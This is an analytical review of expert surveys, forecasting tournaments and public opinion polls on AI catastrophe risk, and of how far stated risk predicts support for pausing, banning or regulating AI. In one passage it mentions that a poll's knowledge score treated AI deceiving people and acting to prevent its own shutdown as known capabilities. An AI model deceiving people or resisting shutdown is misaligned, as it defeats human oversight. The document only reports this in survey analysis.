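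Respondents gave very high probabilities of catastrophe but did not, on average, want more effort on one of the main dangers behind those estimates. The question was about changes from the current allocation, so someone could think a risk enormous but not want more effort on it because it was already well covered compared with others. The lean towards less effort came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more. The results include a correlation of -0.25 between the expected date of AGI and the probability of catastrophe, but do not include one between that probability and the priorities. They also provide little evidence about support for a pause, which was not among the listed categories. One respondent wrote that they would have added it and given it "much more".

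Informal polls in the same communities did offer a pause as an option. In August 2025, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* collected 39 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum:

| Preferred policy | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safe American lab | 5% |

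About 60% favoured a ban or some kind of pause, but only 39% wanted development to stop now. The rest of that 60% would wait for a trigger, so a yes-or-no question about pausing can mislead. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% might think today's systems are safe enough but want a halt at the first sign of a dangerous capability. A pollster would count that person as a supporter or an opponent of a pause depending on the question's wording.

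The same organiser ran a separate poll on the probability of catastrophe. Only 12 people answered the question about mass loss of life, and their median estimate was 15%. Voters chose which polls to answer, so the two sets of results cannot be linked. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a parallel exercise on LessWrong, concluded that rationalists overall seem to prefer a global pause "either now or soon".

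Only about 5% of voters in the forum poll chose acceleration, which seems at odds with a complaint from within the same community. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* takes up the physicist Max Tegmark's claim that people in AI safety have increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely", and places most of effective altruism in that camp. But the complaint is mostly about who holds the money, power and influence in the movement, which a poll of 39 volunteers does not measure.

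*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports an earlier survey of people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It plots each respondent's answer to one risk question against their answer to another. A similar plot with a policy question on one axis would show how far people who put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, 50% or 90% differ on a pause.

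### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Forecasting studies measure probabilities more carefully than any of these surveys, but they mostly do not cover what should be done. The best known is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

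The tournament's organisers set out to compare forecasts, and these medians have no matching answers on policy. They therefore cannot show whether the specialists wanted more restrictions than the superforecasters did, or whether stated probabilities predict policy preferences.

In a follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The concerned group, all subject specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the longer-term risk. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

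The groups were much closer when asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. The concerned group's estimate for 2100 is more than 160 times the sceptics', but its thousand-year estimate is only a third higher. This makes it harder to predict policy preferences from a single number, because a sceptic who cares about the distant future might support more caution than their estimate for 2100 would lead us to expect.

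Two groups this far apart would have been ideal for testing whether forecasts predict policy preferences. If nearly all the concerned participants had wanted a slowdown and nearly all the sceptics had opposed one, the pattern would have been clear even with only 22 people. However, the published comparison is between forecasts and the reasons for them. It shows how persistent a disagreement about risk can be, but not whether people who disagree about risk also prefer different policies.

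The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has the same limitation, since its question about government restrictions asks only for a forecast. The panel's median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress, but this gap doesn't amount to a case for a slowdown. The experts were judging states of the world, and progress could be slow because researchers run into technical obstacles. A world like that might differ greatly from one in which governments hold back companies that could go faster. The experts might therefore expect a deliberate slowdown to reduce the risk by more than 8 percentage points, by less, or not at all.

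*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts because a figure such as a 20% chance of some event gives them little information about whether a particular action would change that chance. It recommends asking for forecasts under different strategies. It adds that even people who accept identical forecasts may choose differently. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently.

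### Estimates with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts for conditional estimates of this kind. A team led from MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

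For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are ("business as usual"), and once assuming that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The top level, "catastrophic", means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That threshold is far below extinction, so these figures are not estimates of p(doom).

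Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With mitigation, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. These are the average estimates for five of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
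| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

The difference between the two columns is closer to a policy judgement than either column alone, because it shows how much good the experts expect mitigation to do. Let *p* be someone's probability of catastrophe without a policy and *q* their probability with it. Let *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the cost of the policy, including any benefits of AI that it delays, measured on the same scale. A person who simply weighs costs against benefits will support the policy if

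(*p* - *q*) × *L* > *C*.

A survey that asks only for a probability measures *p*, or some unknown mixture of *p* and *q*. Suppose one person thinks a policy would cut the risk from 40% to 38%, and another thinks it would cut it from 10% to 2%. The first is much more worried, but the second expects the policy to reduce the risk by four times as many percentage points.

The Delphi study measured *p* and *q* but not *C*. The team says it did not ask which mitigations would work or which ones governments and companies should adopt, and it did not examine their costs or side effects. An expert who expects mitigation to cut a risk from 22% to 12% has therefore predicted its effect without saying whether the mitigation is worth having.

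The description of mitigation was also deliberately brief, so the experts may have imagined different policies, such as safety tests before release or an international treaty. Few people would object to the efforts described, because they were assumed to be pragmatic and cost-effective. We can infer much less from the answers about a pause, which would cost more and might reduce the risk by a different amount. Given the fall in risk to 12%, experts could conclude either that cheaper measures are not enough and a pause is necessary, or that those measures make a pause unnecessary.

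The team leans towards further action, noting that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. However, the team bases this argument on the averages, and nobody asked the 272 experts whether they accept 10% as a limit.

The study's ratings of responsibility are closer to a view about policy. For most risks, the experts assigned high responsibility both to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study defined responsibility partly as how far an actor "should proactively lead or initiate efforts", which is an opinion about what ought to happen. But the rating also covered an actor's ability to address the risk and its part in causing it, and an expert who holds governments responsible may want anything from better standards to a moratorium.

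The team's data are public. If the files link each expert's answers, an analyst could test whether experts with higher estimates assign more responsibility to governments, and whether the effect they expect from mitigation predicts this better than their estimates do. The sample would not represent AI experts in general, because some participants nominated themselves and the team thinks such people may be unusually concerned.

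## Opinion polls of the public

Surveys of specialists include few people who think AI catastrophe is unlikely. Opinion polls include both people who see no danger in AI and people who are almost certain it will destroy humanity. The samples are large, and many polls ask the same people about both risk and policy. Most polls offer categories such as "somewhat likely" instead of asking for a percentage. These answers are less precise, but they still separate people who see more risk from people who see less.

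Pollsters seldom report how those two groups differ on policy. They usually publish a total for each question and break it down by party, age or sex, but not by answers to other questions. The best evidence on the link therefore comes from an early poll whose analysts did examine how the answers were related, and from comparisons between groups and over time.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter calling on developers to stop training their most powerful AI systems for six months. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults about the idea in April. It recruited them through the online survey platform Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. In the pause question, it told respondents that some technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly gave the opposing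 view of others. An estimated 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. An estimated 70% also wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 21% opposed this.

The same people rated how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Only 9% thought it at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. So at least 29% of the public, and most of the pause's supporters, supported a pause without thinking extinction even moderately likely within 50 years. For the agency, this group was at least 48% of the public and more than two-thirds of supporters. If we split the 50-year answers at "moderately likely", the correlation with support could not have exceeded 0.52 for the pause or 0.35 for the agency, even if everyone who thought extinction at least moderately likely had supported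 both.

Rethink Priorities also ran regressions on the individual answers, controlling for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. People who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more likely to support a pause, even after controlling for their worry about AI and their view of its overall effects. Greater worry and greater expectation of harm also predicted support. People who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause and were also more likely to oppose the agency. People who were more worried or thought extinction more likely tended to support the agency too, but those associations were not robust.

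In one sample, beliefs about extinction predicted views on a pause better than they predicted views on an FDA-like agency. A plausible reason is that a regulator appeals to people with many different concerns about AI, from fraud to lost jobs, while a halt is harder to justify without fear of something worse. The regressions may also understate the role of extinction beliefs because they hold worry fixed. If thinking extinction is likely makes people worry, and worry makes them support a policy, the regressions leave out that indirect effect.

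### Early polls on slowing and banning AI

The Sentience Institute, a research group, asked Americans about several restrictions on AI in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 71.0% supported government regulation that slows development, 69.1% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of development, and 62.9% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, according to PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. At least a third of the sample must have supported both the regulation and the ban, so these totals don't show how far people would go if they had to choose one policy. Researchers have run a regression on individual AIMS answers, which is much better evidence on what predicts support.

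PauseAI campaigns for a pause, so it has a reason to list favourable polls. It lists a YouGov poll which found that 83% of American voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event and 72% wanted it to slow down. If one sample gave both answers, at least 55% must have held both views. These figures do not show whether voters who thought a catastrophe possible were more or less likely than the others to want a slowdown. With the smallest possible overlap, 66% of those who thought a catastrophe possible and 100% of the others wanted a slowdown. With the largest, the shares are 87% and 0%. The risk question was also easy to agree with, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree that AI "could" cause a catastrophe.

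Early polls on superhuman AI found more support for delaying it than for banning it. In polling by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, 70% of Americans favoured preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities and 14% were opposed. An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI was favoured by 49% and opposed by 20%. In Britain, YouGov found that 74% supported government action to prevent the quick creation of superhuman AI, and more than 60% supported a treaty with a global ban.

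### Superintelligence in the polls of late 2025

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. In a YouGov poll from spring 2023, 44% had said that AI was somewhat or very likely to cause human extinction. Belief in disaster probably grew, but "destroy humanity" can cover more than extinction, so the change in wording may account for part of the 9-point difference.

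Many people may hold these beliefs only loosely, and a belief that people rarely think about is likely to be a poor predictor of their other opinions. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and that only 4% chose it as the most likely cause of human extinction. In several Western countries, YouGov found that between 9% and 16% put robots or AI among the three most likely causes, while more than half chose nuclear war. SmarterArticles contrasts the 53% with the about 300 people who joined a London protest in February 2026, but few people protest about anything, so the small turnout is weak evidence of what the rest believe.

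The firm Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them descriptions of "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that half thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. On a separate question, 30% said developers should never build superhuman AI, and another 34% or so would allow it only once it was confirmed that people can control it and make it safe.

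The risk question is about a world without safeguards, so someone who answers "very likely" may still expect little danger under strict rules. At least 20% of the sample thought significant harm was very likely but did not say that superhuman AI should never exist.

Bryson Gillette also sorted respondents by how many questions about current AI capabilities they answered correctly.

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
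|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Significant harm very likely without safeguards | 67% | 52% | 30% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Most popular approach | Regulation like pharmaceuticals | Heavily regulated development | Heavily regulated development |
| Second | Heavily regulated development | Regulation like pharmaceuticals | Immediate pause |
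| Third | Regulation like software | Regulation like software | Regulation like software |

A pause ranked among the top three policies only in the group least likely to expect harm. High scorers could still have supported a pause in larger numbers than this group did, if they supported regulation even more. Low scorers were also among the groups most open to unrestricted development, which 39% of them supported. Some of them may have agreed with whatever the poll offered.

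Respondents earned points on the knowledge score for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown, so the score partly measures whether someone thinks AI is dangerous. Some of the association between "knowledge" and concern therefore comes from how the firm built the score. Some respondents also seem to have misread the questions. About 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a "bad" reason not to develop superhuman AI, and at least a few of them probably meant that extinction would be bad.

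At the end of 2025, the public already favoured caution in general by a margin wide enough to limit any correlation between that preference and risk estimates. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

### After the warnings of September 2026

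SmarterArticles recounts a week of public warnings from inside the AI company Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing developers of gambling with people's lives. The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress.

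The firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. 48% wanted AI development to pause, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know.

According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, the pause option combined two ideas, that AI is good enough now and that a pause would reduce the risks. The alternative was to continue for the sake of significant benefits. Respondents with little fear of AI could choose the pause because they had no interest in better chatbots, and those who feared AI might decide against it because they hoped for new medicines.

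SmarterArticles takes the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in the POLITICO poll as a sign that the warnings had moved opinion. A comparison with the 53% in the Yahoo poll can't easily establish this, because a person can see a "moderate risk" without thinking the outcome likely. Someone who puts the chance of destruction at 10% might well answer yes to POLITICO's question and no to Yahoo's.

Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that across all six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and between 45.1% and 50.8% wanted a pause. Support for a pause was lowest in Germany, one of the two countries where fewer people than elsewhere saw at least a moderate risk. This is consistent with a positive link between the two answers, but six countries are too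 few to measure it, and the differences in support are only slightly larger than sampling error.

Two weeks after the POLITICO poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose to slow down. Separately, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development, and 9% opposed them.

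These totals show that many people who are not concerned about human survival still want rules. A quarter of respondents were "not so" or "not at all" concerned, and only 14% did not support the standards. At least 11% of respondents were therefore unconcerned but in favour, which is more than four in ten of the unconcerned. Other worries could explain their support. For example, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

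For most other pairs of answers, the totals are consistent with almost any amount of overlap between the people who gave each answer. The table shows the possible overlap for several pairs and the corresponding range of correlations between the two yes-or-no groupings.

| Poll | Risk answer | Policy answer | Gave both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction at least moderately likely in 50 years, 22% | Pause, 51% | 0–22% | -0.54 to 0.52 |
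| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Harm very likely without safeguards, 50% | Immediate pause, about 64% | 14–50% | -0.75 to 0.75 |
| POLITICO, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk, 63% | Pause, 48% | 11–48% | -0.80 to 0.74 |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned about human survival, 73% | Stop or slow down, 77% | 50–73% | -0.33 to 0.90 |

Every range includes a correlation of zero, and only the 2023 range excludes 0.7, because so few people then thought extinction moderately likely. Given the POLITICO totals, it is possible that nobody who saw at least a moderate risk wanted development to continue, since everyone in that group who did not choose a pause could have answered "don't know".

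Polls on whether AI is moving too fast have the same limits. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll by YouGov and The Economist in which 71% said AI was moving too fast and 51% were pessimistic about its effects on society. At least 20% therefore thought AI was moving too fast but were not pessimistic about its effects. The share saying AI was moving too fast was 64% in the later Associated Press poll and 63% in Pew Research Center's February survey, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). These differences may come from the answer options rather than a change in opinion, since 16% chose "not sure" in the Pew survey.

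One published comparison relates a belief about harm to a policy preference, though the harm is unemployment. A March 2026 poll of 2,500 adults found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want the government to restrict AI (CBS News, 2026). Support for restrictions can therefore accompany beliefs about ordinary harms without any belief in extinction.

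### Differences between parties, ages and users

Breakdowns by group offer another way to test whether risk beliefs account for policy preferences. Suppose support for a policy depends only on whether people expect harm, with a share *s* in favour among those who do and a share *t* among everyone else. If *h* is the share expecting harm in one group and *k* the share in another, then support in the two groups differs by

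(*h* - *k*) × (*s* - *t*).

If the groups differ only in expected harm, the gap in support cannot exceed the gap in expected harm, because *s* - *t* cannot exceed 1. A larger gap in support would mean that the groups also differ in some other way that affects support.

In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 American adults whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on the country over the next ten years. It also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down both answers by group.

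| | Expect a negative impact | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39% | 68% |
| Democrats | 41% | 80% |
| Republicans | 36% | 58% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 54% | 71% |
| Heavy users of AI | 29% | 63% |
| Aged 30–49 | 42% | 64% |
| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 70% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by 5 points on AI's impact but by 22 on regulation. Even a perfect link between views on impact and views on regulation could explain only about 5 of those 22 points. Part of the rest may come from the regulation question, which asks people to judge the government's record while a Republican is president, so a Democrat and a Republican who want the same rules might answer it differently.

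People who don't use AI are 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect it to have a negative impact, but only 8 points more likely to say the government has done too little, and sampling error alone could produce that 8-point gap. Older people expect less harm than those aged 30 to 49 but are, if anything, more in favour of regulation.

The Blaze reports that in the POLITICO poll, 72% of left-leaning voters and 61% of right-leaning voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 58% and 44% supported a pause. The 14-point gap on policy is only slightly larger than the 11-point gap on risk, and sampling error could explain the excess, but risk beliefs could account for most of the policy gap only if their link to support for a pause were nearly perfect. If 60% of people who saw at least a moderate risk wanted a pause, compared with 40% of the rest, the difference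 in risk beliefs would produce a policy gap of only about 2 points.

International competition is one likely reason for the remaining difference. According to Irtafax, nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In 2023, before Trump made opposing a slowdown part of his politics, Rethink Priorities found no difference by party in support for a pause.

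Beliefs about risk cannot easily explain two other differences in the same 2023 poll. The oldest respondents seemed the most supportive of a pause, although belief that AI might cause extinction declined with age. Women were more supportive of a pause than men, but more sceptical that AI would ever surpass human intelligence. Even so, within each age group, the people who fear extinction most may still be the most likely to want a pause.

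### When opinions change

Polls that repeat a question with the same wording can show whether risk beliefs and policy preferences rise together. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share who expected more harm than good in daily life rose 11 points, to 55%.

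Expected harm and demand for regulation rose together, though demand rose only about half as much. In every 100 Americans, roughly 11 more expected harm in daily life and 5 more thought the government was doing too little. These trends do not show whether the same people changed both opinions. The 5 may have been among the 11, or all 11 may have already wanted more regulation, as most people did, while the 5 came from people whose expectations had not changed. The figures also show only net change, since people move in both directions.

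Specific worries about AI can grow while general concern stays the same. In surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. But the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. An analyst who used general concern to track beliefs about risk would have missed that increase.

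The Annenberg Public Policy Center avoided the problem of changing samples in its survey by interviewing the same 1,241 people twice, in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Between waves, the share expecting a negative impact from AI fell by 2.4 points, while the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 2.5 points. The changes within individuals were similarly small, and none of these shifts was statistically significant.

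Opposition to new data centres nearby, by contrast, rose from 49% to 61%, and the increase within individuals was just as large. People changed their minds about a specific policy while the public's overall expectations of AI barely moved. Their reasons may have been local. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll that found widespread worry about how data centres affect water supplies and electricity prices.

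Individual answers were also unstable between the two interviews. People's first answers about AI's impact had a correlation of 0.64 with their answers four months later, and for data centres the correlation was 0.55. Such instability weakens the observed correlation between two questions. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the questions' reliabilities. If we use these figures as the reliabilities, that factor is √(0.64 × 0.55), or about 0.59, so a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as roughly 0.42.

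This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because some people really changed their minds in those four months. Still, if answers about extinction are equally unstable, a poll could show a weak link between answers when the link between people's underlying views is considerably stronger.

### The public and AI researchers on the same questions

Comparisons between experts and the public are usually hard to interpret because the two groups answer different questions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers the same questions about AI systems that can feel and perceive from their own point of view. Each person saw seven randomly chosen statements from a set of 14 about risks, benefits and policy.

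| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Agree such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than others | 59% | 46% |
| Disagree with a government ban | 41% | 66% |
| Agree that governments should regulate now | 66% | 41% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build them | 41% | 17% |
| Agree that developers should start implementing safeguards now | 85% | 68% |
| Reject the idea that governments should never regulate | 70% | 78% |

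The public saw more danger and wanted more restriction, as one would expect if risk beliefs shape policy preferences. But the groups differed by 13 points on danger and by 25 points on both the ban and immediate regulation. By the same reasoning as for political parties, the difference in how many people see extra danger can explain at most about half of the policy gap.

The groups also gave similar forecasts of whether such systems will exist, with a median for 2100 of 60% among the public and 70% among researchers. Researchers may expect more benefits from the systems, trust bans less or dislike restrictions on their own field, but these figures cannot distinguish between the explanations. Most researchers accepted regulation in principle. They were more likely than the public to reject leaving the systems permanently unregulated, and mainly disagreed with the public about how soon regulation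 should come and how strict it should be.

Both groups include people who see more danger but do not want a ban. Among researchers, 46% saw more danger and 66% opposed a ban, so at least 12% did both, if the random subsets who answered each question were alike. Among the public, only 31% agreed with a ban, so at least 28% saw more danger without supporting one, or almost half of those who saw more danger.

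The danger question is a poor substitute for a probability of catastrophe because it compares two kinds of AI, and someone who thinks both are almost harmless can still agree that one is more dangerous. The danger and ban answers could still be cross-tabulated. If the statements were selected fully at random, about 190 members of the public and 134 researchers responded to both, which is enough to detect a strong link in either group but not to measure a weak one precisely.

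## Statistical models of individual answers

Two large studies found very different correlations between individuals' answers on AI risk and on policy. Among American adults in 2023, perceived risk from AI had a correlation of about 0.6 with support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of it. Across seven countries in December 2025, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and agreeing that it needs regulation was 0.11. Much of the gap seems to come from differences in the questions. Neither survey asked for a numerical probability of catastrophe, nor did a third survey, of local officials in the United States.

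### How to read the models

A regression gives each predictor a coefficient. Because survey scales differ, analysts often standardise the coefficients by measuring every answer in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Suppose perceived risk has a standardised coefficient of 0.5. If two people differ by one standard deviation in perceived risk and match on the other predictors, the model predicts that the more worried person's support for the policy will be half a standard deviation higher. The share of variance explained extends the idea of shared variance to several predictors at once. At 0% the model does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and at 100% it predicts every answer exactly. A model that explains 46% of the variance has a typical prediction error only about a quarter smaller than guessing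 the average would give.

### Slowing and banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave to the AIMS survey between May and July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about risk from 1 to 7. The first was "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and the other three were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the USA, and future generations. The researchers averaged the four ratings to measure perceived risk. Average agreement was lowest for extinction (3.86) and highest for harm to future generations (5.07).

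The team also built two measures of policy support, each the average of three ratings. The slowdown measure combined support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation, scored in reverse. The ban measure combined support for bans on AGI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such systems, and on the development of sentience in AI.

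Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans, which means it explained 36% and 41% of the variance. This link is much stronger than any the polls' totals could establish, but there are still many exceptions. If both scales follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 means that about 30% of people are in the upper half on one scale and the lower half on the other.

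The full model adds three kinds of trust as well as age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and exposure to AI. These are the standardised coefficients for risk and trust, with 95% confidence intervals that follow from the published t-statistics:

| Predictor | Support for a slowdown | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 (0.44 to 0.54) | 0.59 (0.54 to 0.64) |
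| Trust in AI technologies | -0.18 (-0.25 to -0.11) | -0.16 (-0.23 to -0.09) |
| Trust in government | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) |
| Trust in AI companies | -0.14 (-0.21 to -0.07) | 0.05 (-0.02 to 0.12) |
| Variance explained by the full model | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support for both policies. Its coefficient is nearly three times the next largest for a slowdown and nearly four times for bans. On the original scales, someone who scores 1.6 points higher on perceived risk should score about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and about 1 point higher on support for bans. Demographic characteristics, political orientation and exposure to AI together explain only 8% of the variance in support for a slowdown and 6% for bans.

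The question format may have strengthened these links. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and agreement raised the score on all four risk statements and all three ban statements. The slowdown measure included one statement for which agreement lowered the score, which may partly explain its slightly lower correlation with risk. Bullock and colleagues tested whether a single factor could explain most of the variation in all their main measures. It explained 37%, below the usual warning level of 50%, but they acknowledge that this test does not rule out the problem. They also note that the survey's focus on risk and safety may have influenced people's answers.

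The larger difficulty in predicting policy preferences from p(doom) is that three of the four risk statements are about unspecified harm. Someone who strongly disagrees that AI will cause extinction but strongly agrees with the other three statements scores 5.5, well above the average of 4.56. The correlation of 0.60 is therefore between a general sense of danger and support for a slowdown. The correlation for belief in extinction alone could be higher or lower, and anyone could calculate it because the AIMS data are public. Rethink Priorities came closer to measuring a stated probability when it asked how likely extinction was within 50 years, but its respondents chose from verbal categories.

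### Trust as a rival predictor

Bullock and colleagues built their model in steps, which shows how far trust and perceived risk overlap. Adding the three kinds of trust to the demographic model raised the explained variance in support for a slowdown from 8% to 28%, and in support for bans from 6% to 20%. Adding perceived risk then raised both figures to 46%.

Perceived risk thus added 18 percentage points for a slowdown and 26 for bans after the other predictors were in the model. By itself, it accounts for 36% and 41%. So about half of its predictive power for a slowdown, and more than a third for bans, is shared with trust and demographics. A regression cannot determine how much of the shared part is due to each predictor.

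Before Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to the model, people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of bans, with a coefficient of -0.11. Afterwards the coefficient was 0.05 and no longer significant. The researchers suggest that trust in the private sector may matter mainly because it affects how risky people think AI is. A person who believes that developers put safety before profit would see less danger and so less need for a ban. But the coefficient would change in the same way if people first decided that AI was dangerous and then lost trust in the companies building it.

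Trust in government has a simple correlation close to zero with support for either policy, but its coefficient in the full model is positive. This is because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI and the companies that make it, and those attitudes are associated with opposition to restrictions. Among people with equal trust in AI and AI companies, those who trust the government more are more supportive of restrictions.

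The measure of government trust also included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it partly records whether people think regulation would work. That belief should affect their policy preference as well as the size of the risk. When the team used only the question about trust, the coefficient fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for a slowdown and from 0.12 to 0.08 for bans. This suggests belief in the government's power to regulate accounts for some of the link.

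### Support for regulation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They measured three attitudes with one seven-point question each: whether AI is an opportunity or a risk (from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk"), how predictable its consequences for society are, and agreement that "AI requires regulation". Average agreement on regulation was 5.28, and national averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

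Perceived risk and support for regulation had a correlation of 0.11, so they shared only about 1% of their variance. People who thought AI's consequences unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less supportive of regulation (-0.07). Support for international cooperation on global problems predicted support for regulating AI better (0.23) than perceived risk did.

The link appears stronger in a regression that compares groups while holding country, demographics, trust, knowledge and ideology fixed. People on the risk side of the scale supported regulation by 0.63 points more than people on the opportunity side, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.78. That is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. But other characteristics produced gaps of similar size:

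| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| High rather than low education | 0.66 points |
| AI mostly a risk rather than an opportunity | 0.63 points |
| High rather than low income | 0.62 points |
| Aged 65 or over rather than 18–34 | 0.60 points |

The whole model explained 15% of the variance, about a third as much as the AIMS model.

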